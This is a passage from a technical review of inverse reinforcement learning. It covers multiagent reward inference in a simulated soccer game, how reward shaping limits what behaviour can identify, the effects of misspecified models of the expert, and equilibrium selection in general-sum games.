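
Even with the best prior, the observer learns little about shots that the players avoid. If A never shoots from a state, equilibrium requires only that shooting there be no better than what A does instead. This gives an upper limit on the reward for the shot but no lower limit.

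Suppose the observer already knows that carrying the ball is worth 0.6 to A in a state where a shot would succeed with probability 0.3. After a shot, the game restarts with each player equally likely to have the ball, which is worth zero on average because the game is symmetric. The observer therefore learns that the shot's reward is at most 0.6. A prior mean of 0.5 already satisfies this condition, so the estimate would not change, whereas a prior mean of 0.8 would lead to an estimate of 0.6. The observer learns much more from a shot that A sometimes takes as part of a mixed strategy, because that shot must be exactly as good as the other actions A uses in that state.

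Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the strongest prior while varying the exchange rate from 0 to 1. The inferred shot probabilities became less accurate as the exchange rate fell. When players rarely lose the ball in a collision, they prefer to carry it to the goal. With an exchange rate of 0.2, a player who meets the opponent on four successive moves still has the ball with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41. Lin and colleagues argue that nobody would then take a shot with a success probability of 0.3 or 0.1.

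Their calculation leaves out the discount factor, which makes a later goal worth less. From a square where the shot probability is 0.3, the goal is three moves away, so carrying the ball is worth 0.8³ × 0.9³, or 0.37, even with a collision on every move. That is still more than 0.3, but it also ignores the disadvantage of giving the opponent the ball.

The strong covariance cannot fill these gaps, because it links only shots from the same square. An observer who believed that accuracy falls gradually with distance could add correlations between neighbouring squares, much as Ramachandran and Amir's Ising prior links neighbouring states. The observer could then use the shots that players take to learn about the ones they avoid.

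### Playing with the inferred rewards

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the inferred rewards are good enough for a player to use. A new player, C, watches A and B play at an exchange rate of 0.6, then replaces A at exchange rates of 0, 0.4 and 1. For each new rate, C computes a minimax policy from the inferred rewards, and B computes one from the true rewards. The table gives C's share of the games that had a winner, out of 10,000 rounds at each exchange rate.

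| C's rewards | Rate 0 | Rate 0.4 | Rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 49.4% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| None (random play) | 22.9% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| Weak mean, weak covariance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium mean, weak covariance | 36.3% | 37.6% | 39.0% |
| Strong mean, weak covariance | 49.3% | 37.6% | 37.3% |
| Weak mean, strong covariance | 50.7% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| Medium mean, strong covariance | 49.8% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
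| Strong mean, strong covariance | 49.8% | 49.2% | 49.8% |

With any of the three strong-covariance priors, C did about as well as a player who knew the true rewards. The differences between these three rows are small enough to be due to chance, so reducing the error in the shot probabilities from 0.0671 to 0.0259 made no detectable difference to C's results.

With the weakest prior, C did worse than a player who moved at random. At an exchange rate of 0, C can never lose the ball in a collision and starts with it about half the time, so C must have failed to score even when nobody could take the ball away. This may be because the weak mean rewards possession at every step. Under that mean, keeping the ball forever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, while shooting is worth only 0.8 because it leads to a restart with an expected value of zero.

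The inferred rewards have to make the observed policies an equilibrium at an exchange rate of 0.6, so they differ from the prior mean. But the program changes the prior mean as little as possible, so scoring may be only just as good as keeping the ball. When keeping the ball becomes safer, never scoring can become the better policy. This would explain the result at an exchange rate of 0, but it doesn't obviously explain the result at 1, where every collision transfers the ball.

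Lin and colleagues found that larger errors in the rewards generally went with fewer wins, and that wins fell suddenly at the largest error. The journal version of the study, *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2018), analysed sensitivity to the prior in more detail. According to Lin, Adams and Beling's summary, it found the same trend but concluded that distance from the true rewards can be a misleading measure of the quality of the estimated rewards. In the table, for example, the medium and strong means with the weak covariance led to similar errors in the shot probabilities, 0.2169 and 0.2058. At an exchange rate of 0, however, C won 36% of the decided games with the medium mean and 49% with the strong one.

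These results assume that the player has observed two complete, exact policies. From a record of actual play, an observer would need about 2,500 visits to a state to estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of one percentage point. For 800 states, this means at least two million moves, and more if the players visited some states less often than others. States that they never reached would remain unobserved however long they played. The near-even results against B therefore show what the best priors can achieve when both policies are known exactly, and C might do considerably worse after watching an ordinary number of games.

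### Treating the opponent as part of the environment

The observer knows B's policy and can therefore include B's behaviour in the transition probabilities. A then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which can be analysed without game theory. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that if single-agent IRL worked in this setting, a method for games would be unnecessary.

For the comparison, their extended version of Qiao and Beling's single-agent method infers

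r(s, a¹) = Σ_a² π²(a² | s) r(s, a¹, a²)

which is the average reward A gets from action a¹ when B follows the observed policy π². This replaces the 36 rewards in each state with six.

The averaging can remove the information the observer wants. In matching pennies, if Odd shows heads and tails equally often, Even's average reward is zero for either choice. An observer who inferred these averages correctly would still conclude that Even has nothing at stake. If Odd then started showing heads 80% of the time, heads would be worth 0.6 to Even, but the inferred reward would still be zero.

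Treating others as part of the environment can be reasonable when none of them individually matters much. Lin, Adams and Beling give the example of a stock market with many traders, whose individual effects tend to cancel out, so a trader can treat the rest of the market as a random process. The approximation is poor if a few large traders dominate the market, because each must consider how the others will respond. Lin, Adams and Beling say this was the case in cryptocurrency trading.

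In soccer, the single-agent approach also discards evidence because, as in the half-and-half game, it leaves out the constraints from the second player's side. Soccer is zero-sum, so B's defending depends on the same rewards as A's attacking. If B leaves A free to shoot from one square but rushes to defend another, this is evidence about A's shots.

### The game-based player against the single-agent player

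Lin and colleagues first compared the methods without shooting, using the weak mean and weak covariance. When plotted, the rewards inferred by the method for games were generally closer to the true ones. They then added shooting and used the strong covariance with each of the three means. The single-agent method failed to give a reasonable estimate of A's shot probabilities with any of the means.

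In the final test, A used rewards from the single-agent method and B used rewards from the method for games. Each computed a minimax policy as if its own rewards were correct. The table gives B's share of the decided games in 5,000 rounds.

| Prior mean, with strong covariance | Rate 0 | Rate 0.6 | Rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 77.1% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Strong | 100% | 100% | 100% |

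The players would be evenly matched if both knew the true rewards, so the method for games has a clear advantage with every prior. But the advantage does not grow or shrink steadily as the prior mean improves. The single-agent player won some games with the medium mean and none with the strong mean, which describes the goals more accurately. Lin and colleagues do not explain this, but they suggest that single-agent IRL does worse in general because it treats the opponent as passive, has difficulty with mixed strategies and cannot fully capture the information in an equilibrium.

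B's score of 100% at an exchange rate of 0 mainly shows how badly A played. A had the ball at the start of about half the rounds and could not lose it in a collision, yet never scored. B could do nothing to stop A in those rounds, so A's failure to anticipate B's moves cannot be the reason. The rewards that the single-agent method inferred for A's own actions must have been bad enough to keep A from scoring.

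The test also used the single-agent rewards to compute a minimax policy, which they don't suit. Computing a minimax policy requires knowing how the reward depends on both players' actions, but r(s, a¹) is the same whatever B does. When B has the ball, A's model therefore gives the same immediate reward whether B shoots or stands still. The comparison omitted A's best response to B's observed policy, which would be a more natural use of the method. It also omitted copying the original player's policy, which at an exchange rate of 0.6 could let A do as well as B without any inferred rewards.

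The 5,000 rounds make each percentage fairly precise, but each row of the table depends on one reward function from each method, inferred from a single bipolicy in a single game. More rounds would not show whether the method for games would have the same advantage on a larger field or with different shot probabilities.

### Later comparisons

Lin's 2017 doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning Approaches to Multi-Agent Inverse Learning Problems*, reports that its multi-agent methods do better than single-agent IRL and a decentralised alternative. The decentralised method infers each player's rewards separately. It assumes the players are in equilibrium and uses a margin and a penalty to choose among the rewards consistent with that assumption, much as Ng and Russell's algorithm does.

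The margin again doesn't help in states where a player uses a mixed strategy. The decentralised method also lacks the Gaussian prior, so it can't use the information in the strong covariance. If it does worse, some of the difference may come from lacking the prior rather than from how it treats the game.

Lin, Adams and Beling ran the soccer game again with these two methods as opponents for a player whose rewards came from a related method that does not assume a zero-sum game. They used six similar priors and three exchange rates, with 5,000 rounds for each combination, and this time they reported ties. The player with decentralised rewards did not win any of the 90,000 rounds.

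The single-agent player won some rounds with the medium mean and strong covariance but none with any other prior. With that prior, its opponent won 68% to 74% of the rounds that had a winner, compared with 62% to 77% in the original study. The odd result for the medium mean is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the simulated games, though the rerun does not explain it.

Many of the rounds behind the scores of 100% were also ties. With the strong mean, the strong covariance and an exchange rate of 0.4, the single-agent player lost 26% of the rounds and tied the other 74%. With an exchange rate of 0, it lost 50% and tied the rest, which is what we would expect if the opponent scored every time it started with the ball and the single-agent player never scored.

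This rerun comes from the same research group and uses the same field, so it does not show how well the results carry over to other games. Even for this small field, a full covariance matrix for the 28,800 rewards has 829 million entries. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that methods based on tables and quadratic programming, including Lin and colleagues' method, are unsuitable for large games with unknown dynamics.

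## What behaviour cannot reveal and what a wrong model of the expert does

Even with unlimited data and the right model of the expert, an observer may be unable to tell two reward functions apart, because both lead to the same behaviour. If the model is wrong, more data can make the observer more certain of a false answer.

### Reward shaping

Potential-based reward shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. The agent receives an extra γΦ(s′) for reaching state s′ and pays Φ(s) for leaving s. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit the idea to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. The new reward function is

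R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

To find its optimal Q-values, try Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) in the Bellman equation. The right-hand side becomes

R′(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) [max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)]

The potentials of the next states cancel, which leaves Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The Bellman equation has only one solution, so this expression gives the optimal Q-values for R′. Shaping therefore lowers the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s).

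In the Boltzmann formula, the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels too. The likelihood of any record D is the same under R and R′, and Bayes' rule gives

p(R′ | D) / p(R | D) = p(R′) / p(R)

For the cat with γ = 0.9, let the potential be −5 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall.

| Room and action | Original reward | Original Q* | Shaped reward | Shaped Q* |
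|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Hall, cross | 0 | 9 | −4.5 | 9 |
| Kitchen, stay | 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Kitchen, cross | 1 | 9.1 | 6 | 14.1 |

The cat's preferences are very different under the shaped reward, which makes it dislike the trip to the kitchen and enjoy the trip back. But the right move is still worth 0.9 more than the wrong one in both rooms, so with β = 2 the cat makes the right move 86% of the time under either reward. If the original reward is three times as probable as the shaped one under the prior, it will still be three times as probable after a million observed moves.

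Ramachandran and Amir's prior excludes this shaped reward, because they let the reward depend only on the state. A shaped reward can meet that condition only if the expected potential of the next state is the same for every action. In the cat's house, this requires both rooms to have the same potential, so shaping only adds a constant to every reward. An observer who knows β can then learn how much more the cat likes the kitchen than the hall, though that conclusion depends partly on the prior.

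Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a known β, only one other kind of change to the reward leaves a Boltzmann-rational expert's policy the same. When the reward depends on the next state, it can be redistributed across next states as long as each action's expected reward in each state stays the same. For example, the observer can't tell whether an action always earns 1, or earns 2 after one of two equally likely outcomes and nothing after the other.

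Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds a similar limit for agents that update their choices exactly by Bayes' rule when they receive new information. From the change in choices, an observer can infer how much more attractive one action has become than another in the same context, but not the overall level of reward in that context.

### Shaping in stochastic games

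The derivation also works for two-player zero-sum games. Shaping changes player 1's reward to

r′(s, a¹, a²) = r(s, a¹, a²) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a¹, a²) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Player 2 receives the opposite of this, so the game remains zero-sum. For any bipolicy π, the same substitution gives

V′_π(s) = V_π(s) − Φ(s)

Q′_π(s, a¹, a²) = Q_π(s, a¹, a²) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping lowers every entry in a state's Q-value matrix by Φ(s). The minimax value falls by the same amount, but the players' best strategies do not change, so Shapley's equation holds for the same bipolicies. Shaping also leaves a QRE unchanged, because the common term cancels from both players' choice probabilities. In games that are not zero-sum, each player's reward can have its own potential.

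Therefore, neither Lin and colleagues' 0/1 likelihood nor a QRE likelihood can distinguish a game from its shaped versions. In the soccer simulation, the observer can choose 800 numbers, one potential for each state, without changing either player's behaviour. Only the prior can determine these numbers, which helps explain why the strong covariance matrix was so useful. That matrix requires all actions other than shooting to have the same reward in a given state, whereas a potential that varied from square to square would usually make some moves more rewarding than others.

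### A second environment or discount factor

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an expert that receives, at each step, the usual reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy. Like a Boltzmann-rational expert, it chooses actions by an exponential formula, but its Q-values are calculated on the assumption that it will keep randomising. Skalse and colleagues show that the two models leave the same reward functions indistinguishable.

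With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk entries. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can choose the remaining n numbers freely, as a value function v. For each choice of v, exactly one reward function explains the policy:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) v(s′)

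This reward is λ log π(a | s) shaped with the potential −v. We cannot tell from the policy how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to.

A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can separate these two sources, because it weights future states differently. Suppose another cat has γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9. Under the original reward in the table, it crosses from the hall with probability 0.73. Under the shaped reward, the penalty for the trip outweighs its later benefits, and the probability falls to 0.05. If the original reward is the true one and the observer starts with even odds, the observer needs to see about two moves from the hall, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

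Cao and colleagues prove that two such experts determine the reward up to a constant if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ in a suitable way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward remains ambiguous if shaping it differently in the two environments can produce the same new reward function. For example, if the model covers two houses with no path between them, raising all the rewards in one house by the same amount leaves the cat's choices unchanged in both environments, because the cat never gets to choose between the houses.

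The two environments must also differ enough to be useful in practice. If the second cat's discount factor were 0.89, the two rewards would predict crossing probabilities of 0.856 and 0.843, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 4,700 moves instead of two. Cao and colleagues make the same point about the system of linear equations the observer has to solve for the value functions. If the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the solution.

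*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers experts who share a reward function but differ in their transition probabilities or discount rates. The shared reward is a strong assumption if the experts are different people, but it is easier to defend if they are one person observed in several situations.

If the expert acts under a deadline, the observer may not need a second expert to identify the reward. Kuno Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that behaviour over a fixed number of steps can identify a reward that does not change over time, provided the transitions are deterministic and suitably connected. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions. The last decision depends only on the immediate reward and any terminal reward, while earlier decisions also depend on the rewards still to come. Comparing the expert's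 choices at different times therefore separates the immediate reward from later ones. In the cat's house, two decisions starting in the hall are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the observer knows the terminal reward and the exact choice probabilities.

Observers can also ask the expert to compare short pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues consider an expert who makes these choices with Boltzmann noise. With unlimited comparisons and a known β, the choices determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, because the expert can compare a single step with doing nothing. Without noise, the observer would learn less, because the choices would show only the order of the options.

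### When the ambiguity matters to the apprentice

If the apprentice acts in the expert's environment with the expert's discount factor, shaping is harmless because it changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. All the reward functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational expert perfectly therefore rank policies in the same order, and the apprentice can plan with any of them.

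The guarantee is weaker for an expert who never errs. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate show that such an expert's behaviour reveals the optimal policies only if the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Even then, it does not generally reveal how the other policies rank. If the expert takes only one of several equally good actions, an inferred reward may make the wrong policies optimal. In the extreme case, the inferred reward is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

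The guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. Suppose the apprentice moves to a house where the door from the hall opens on only one attempt in five. Under the original reward, the apprentice should keep trying, which has a value of 6.4. Under the shaped reward in the table, each attempt gives a reward of −4.5 and an expected later benefit of only 0.9 × 0.2 × 15 = 2.7, so the apprentice stays in the hall forever.

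The problem is that the table assigns the −4.5 to the attempt. If the penalty applied only when the cat reached the kitchen, shaping would still be harmless, because Ng and colleagues' result holds for any transition probabilities. But in the first house every attempt succeeded, so the cat's behaviour could not show whether it disliked trying to reach the kitchen or arriving there.

Changing the discount factor can do as much damage. With γ = 0.5, the shaped reward makes the apprentice stay in the hall and leave the kitchen, the reverse of what the original reward requires. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when two functions rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that if the reward can depend on the next state, then after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, two reward functions that fit the old behaviour perfectly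 can be a distance of 1 apart. The same holds after any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

These are worst cases over all reward functions, and a prior can make the bad ones improbable. But if the prior gives more weight to the wrong member of the set, behaviour from the first environment can't correct it. Lazzati and Metelli showed that the posterior mean is still the best reward to plan with on average in a new environment. However, that average is taken over reward functions whose relative weights come entirely from the prior.

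### Preferences and irrationality

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the expert turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a person's reward function into a policy. In their setting, the observer knows the complete policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

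Any reward function will do, because the observer can combine it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. If a cat always goes to the kitchen and stays there, at least four explanations fit:

- It likes the kitchen and plans well.
- It hates the kitchen and plans as badly as possible.
- It wants nothing and moves out of habit.
- It looks only one step ahead and, in each room, likes the action it takes there.

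When the expert's planner is unknown, the likelihood of the behaviour given a reward is an average over possible planners, so computing it requires a prior on planners. Observing the expert in more environments does not remove the need for this prior, because a person who maximises a reward R and a person who minimises −R behave the same way in every environment.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function, and argue that this doesn't help:

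1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy, and this takes very little code. No pair that explains the policy can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can turn the policy into an absurd pair. For example, it can assign a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to the others, and add a planner that looks one step ahead. Such pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity.
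3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes little code, so the opposite of the correct explanation is about as simple as the correct one.
4. The correct explanation has to specify how people go wrong. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to contain many such details, so it is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

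The first three steps have proofs, given a programming language in which the operations are short, but the fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between people and even within one person, so explaining a policy requires information that the policy does not contain. However, the shortest program for a person's policy might work by storing what the person wants and how they plan. The correct pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, and a simplicity prior would at least not make it much less probable.

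Another possible reply is that explanations can be "about as simple" as each other and still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit of program halves the prior probability, a pair that needs ten more bits is 1,024 times less probable. A simplicity prior could therefore strongly favour either the correct explanation or its opposite, since a difference of a few bits can depend on the choice of programming language, and we could not tell from any behaviour which language was right.

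Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One such assumption is that β is positive. In the left-or-right example, an expert with β = 2 and a reward of 1 on the left goes left with probability 0.86, and so does an expert with β = −2 and a reward of −1 on the left. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's gamma prior on β allows only positive values, so it rules out the second expert.

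### Confident and wrong

Suppose an expert can go left for a reward of 1 after one step, or right for a reward of 2 after five steps. The expert is impatient, with γ = 0.5, so going left is worth 0.5 and going right only 0.06. With β = 2, the expert goes left 71% of the time. The observer knows β and the reward on the left, but assumes that γ is 0.9. The observer then explains the choices by solving

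0.9 − 0.9⁵ r = 0.5 − 0.5⁵ × 2

which gives a reward of r = 0.78 on the right. With a broad prior, the posterior after 100 choices is centred near 0.78 with a standard deviation of about 0.19. After 10,000 choices, the standard deviation is 0.02, although the true reward is 2. A patient apprentice who trusts this posterior will go left for a value of 0.9 when going right is worth 1.18.

In general, the posterior concentrates on the reward functions whose predictions are closest in KL divergence to the actual behaviour, even if none of them is close to the truth. AVRIL's overconfidence comes from an approximation, but this error occurs even when the observer computes the posterior exactly. Checking the model's predictions may not expose the error, since the wrong model here predicts exactly the right share of left turns.

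Skalse and Abate identify which errors are tolerable when the observer has unlimited data and keeps the expert's environment. If the apprentice needs only the right optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works for any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The impatient expert fails this condition because the best action with a discount factor of 0.9 is to go right.

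If the apprentice must rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β. The model of an expert who never errs is not robust to any error by either standard. Neither model is generally robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. These results concern the models rather than particular algorithms, so they also apply to recent methods that keep the Boltzmann likelihood, such as Bajgar and colleagues' QVIRL.

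Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward if the model's policy varies continuously with the reward. The problem arises when rewards are close to zero. If the cat prefers the kitchen by only 0.01, it crosses from the hall with probability 0.5045, and if it prefers the hall by 0.01, the probability is 0.4955. A tiny error in the model of its behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding very small rewards, since an agent is unlikely to care so little about everything.

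### How much a small error matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study the same question for maximum likelihood, which picks the reward parameters θ that make the behaviour most probable. For any record of continuous actions, they construct a worst-case demonstrator whose policy is as close as desired to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, and real people are unlikely to be biased in exactly those places.

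For smoother behaviour, they prove a reassuring bound. Let π be the demonstrator's policy, π̃ the assumed model, and θ̃ and θ the inferred and true parameters. If the logarithms of both policies are strongly concave in the parameters, with curvature at least c, then

E‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) E_s[KL(π ‖ π̃)]

The expectation on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits. Concavity rules out cases where raising a reward first makes an action less likely and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, so an observer can't assume that it holds.

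They also bound the divergence that impatience causes. If the demonstrator's discount factor is γ_d and the observer assumes γ, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ − γ_d| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ_d))

For two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this is 20. For comparison, a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has a divergence of 0.64 from a fair coin. The bound shows that the error disappears as the model improves, but not that a moderate error is harmless.

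The experiments are more informative about moderate errors. In three gridworlds, the demonstrator could walk to a distant goal with an unknown reward or stop at a waypoint worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Hong and colleagues made the simulated demonstrators either impatient or too confident that their moves would succeed. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew at most linearly with the divergence between the policies. They found the same in a version of Lunar Lander where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position, including when the demonstrators were still learning to fly.

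Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these flights and used it as the true demonstrator. As they gradually changed the observer's model from a near-optimal pilot to this human policy, the inferred landing position steadily improved. This is encouraging, but they improved the model by mixing in the demonstrator's own policy. An observer who has to guess at people's biases may change the model in a less helpful way. The tests also had only one unknown reward parameter, and the theory assumes that the data identify the true reward, so neither covers the ambiguity caused by shaping.

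### Modelling the expert's biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how a wrong model of the expert affects the full posterior over rewards. They generated 20 random problems with ten states and two actions. Three rewards were unknown, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The simulated experts had one of several biases, such as impatience, optimism or an illusion of control over chance events. Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, and computed the posteriors exactly from up to 30 steps of behaviour.

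Observers who treated the biased experts as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 did very badly, in some cases worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. Performance was measured by log loss, the average of −log p(R | D) for the true reward. With 64 equally likely candidates, ignoring the behaviour gives a loss of log 64, or 4.16. Log loss penalises confident errors heavily, so an observer who assigns very low probabilities to the true reward can exceed that figure.

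In one of their gridworlds, for example, an impatient expert goes to a nearby reward because it does not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one farther away. A Boltzmann observer concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger, which is the same mistake as in the left-or-right example with γ = 0.5.

The expert's bias often helped the observer infer the reward when the observer knew what the bias was. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, the driver planned three, five or seven steps ahead, and the observer knew how many.

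| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 |

The driver with the longest horizon merged into traffic in much the same way under all four reward functions, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one it had. The drivers with short horizons left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour revealed what they wanted.

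The observer doesn't need to know the bias exactly. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two types of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. These experiments used simulated experts, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to score the posterior.

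Inferring β is the easiest remedy, but it addresses the error that matters least to the ranking of policies. In the example with the impatient expert, an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 and allows any positive β will still conclude from the frequent left turns that going left is worth more. This implies a reward of less than 1.52 on the right, so even if inferring β widens the posterior, the true value of 2 remains excluded.

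Inferring the discount factor works better, provided the expert faces varied choices. From the original choice alone, the observer can't distinguish γ = 0.5 and a reward of 2 on the right from γ = 0.9 and a reward of 0.78. If that reward is moved to only two steps away, the expert should go left 50% of the time under the first explanation and 63% under the second. The first prediction is correct, but γ = 0.74 with a reward of 1.34 fits both sets of choices equally well, so the observer needs a third delay to rule it out.

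Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with specific biases of this kind, such as discounting the near future more steeply than the distant future. The observer still has to suspect the right bias. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that started close to noisy rationality and then adapted to the expert's behaviour. According to Chan and colleagues, this improved very little on assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah and colleagues attributed the small gain to the network planning less reliably than an exact algorithm.

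## Games with several equilibria and observers who also play

In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same value. If each player follows a different equilibrium, the resulting pair of strategies is an equilibrium too. Neither fact holds in general-sum games, where the players' interests can partly coincide and one equilibrium may be better for both players than another. The 0/1 likelihood from the zero-sum program therefore does not carry over, because a pair of reward functions no longer determines what the players will do. The probability of a bipolicy π becomes

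p(π | r₁, r₂) = σ(π | r₁, r₂) if π is an equilibrium for r₁ and r₂, and 0 otherwise

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two players' reward functions. The selection rule σ gives the probability that the players settle on π when other equilibria exist. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (2019) calls a model without such a rule incomplete, because knowing all the payoffs still leaves several possible outcomes.

### Two hunters go north

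Suppose two hunters each choose to go north or south. A stag lives on one side and hares on the other. A hunter who goes after hares gets 2 whatever the other does. If both go after the stag, each gets 3, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. The hunters know where the stag is, but the observer considers the two sides equally likely.

Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to hares would get 2 instead of 3. Hunting hares is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched would get nothing. (In a third equilibrium, which the observer ignores here, both hunters randomise.)

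The observer sees both hunters go north. If hunters always choose the equilibrium with the higher payoffs, the stag must be in the north. If they always choose the safe equilibrium, the hares must be there. So the same prior and behaviour lead to opposite conclusions under the two selection rules. If the hunters choose the higher-payoff equilibrium with probability w, the posterior probability that the stag is in the north is w.

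Watching for longer helps only an observer who knows something about w. The observer should expect the same trips if the stag is in the north and w = 0.8 as if the stag is in the south and w = 0.2. If the observer's prior for w is symmetric around one half, the posterior probability of each location stays at one half. Adding noise to the players' choices does not solve the problem, because a stag hunt can also have more than one quantal response equilibrium.

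Economists often meet this problem when they model two firms deciding whether to enter a market that is profitable for only one of them. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) uses such a game, in which either firm entering alone can be an equilibrium, and treats the selection rule as unknown. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) traces this approach to Elie Tamer's work in 2003. Suppose that under some candidate payoffs, "only firm 1 enters" is the sole equilibrium in 30% of markets and one of two equilibria in another 20%. Firm 1 should then be alone in 30% to 50% of markets, so an observed share of 45% is compatible with those payoffs but 60% is not.

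Leaving the equilibrium selection rule open gives only a range of possible payoffs, but guessing the rule can be worse. In simulations, *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) finds that a test which assumes equilibria are selected independently across markets can reject true hypotheses too often when the selections are related.

Two other methods also avoid choosing a rule. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, estimate the whole set of payoffs under which the observed play is an equilibrium. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) describes a method that looks for payoffs under which the observed frequencies form an approximate correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions and privately tells each player their own, and neither player gains by disobeying.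 Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and so is any mixture of Nash equilibria. In the hunters' case, both methods would treat both locations of the stag as possible.

### Five solution concepts

Lin, Adams and Beling instead assume that the observer knows which kind of solution the players have agreed on. They consider five:

- A utilitarian cooperative strategy maximises the sum of the two players' values, even if one player would gain by deviating.
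- An adversarial equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player loses if the other deviates.
- A coordination equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that gives each player the highest payoff available to that player anywhere in the game.
- A utilitarian correlated equilibrium has the highest total value of all correlated equilibria.
- A utilitarian Nash equilibrium has the highest total value of all Nash equilibria.

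Hunting hares is the adversarial equilibrium of the hunters' game, since a hunter who hunts hares loses nothing if the other hunter leaves. The other four concepts select hunting the stag, so an observer who assumes the wrong concept would be certain of the wrong location.

For the first three concepts, the observer can find a MAP estimate by solving a convex quadratic program. As in the zero-sum case, the program looks for the permitted rewards closest to the prior means, but it now has a separate list of rewards for each player. In the notation of the zero-sum program, π is an adversarial equilibrium if and only if

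(B(i, π²) − B_π) D_π r₁ ≤ 0 and (B(π¹, j) − B_π) D_π r₂ ≤ 0

(B(π¹, j) − B_π) D_π r₁ ≥ 0 and (B(i, π²) − B_π) D_π r₂ ≥ 0

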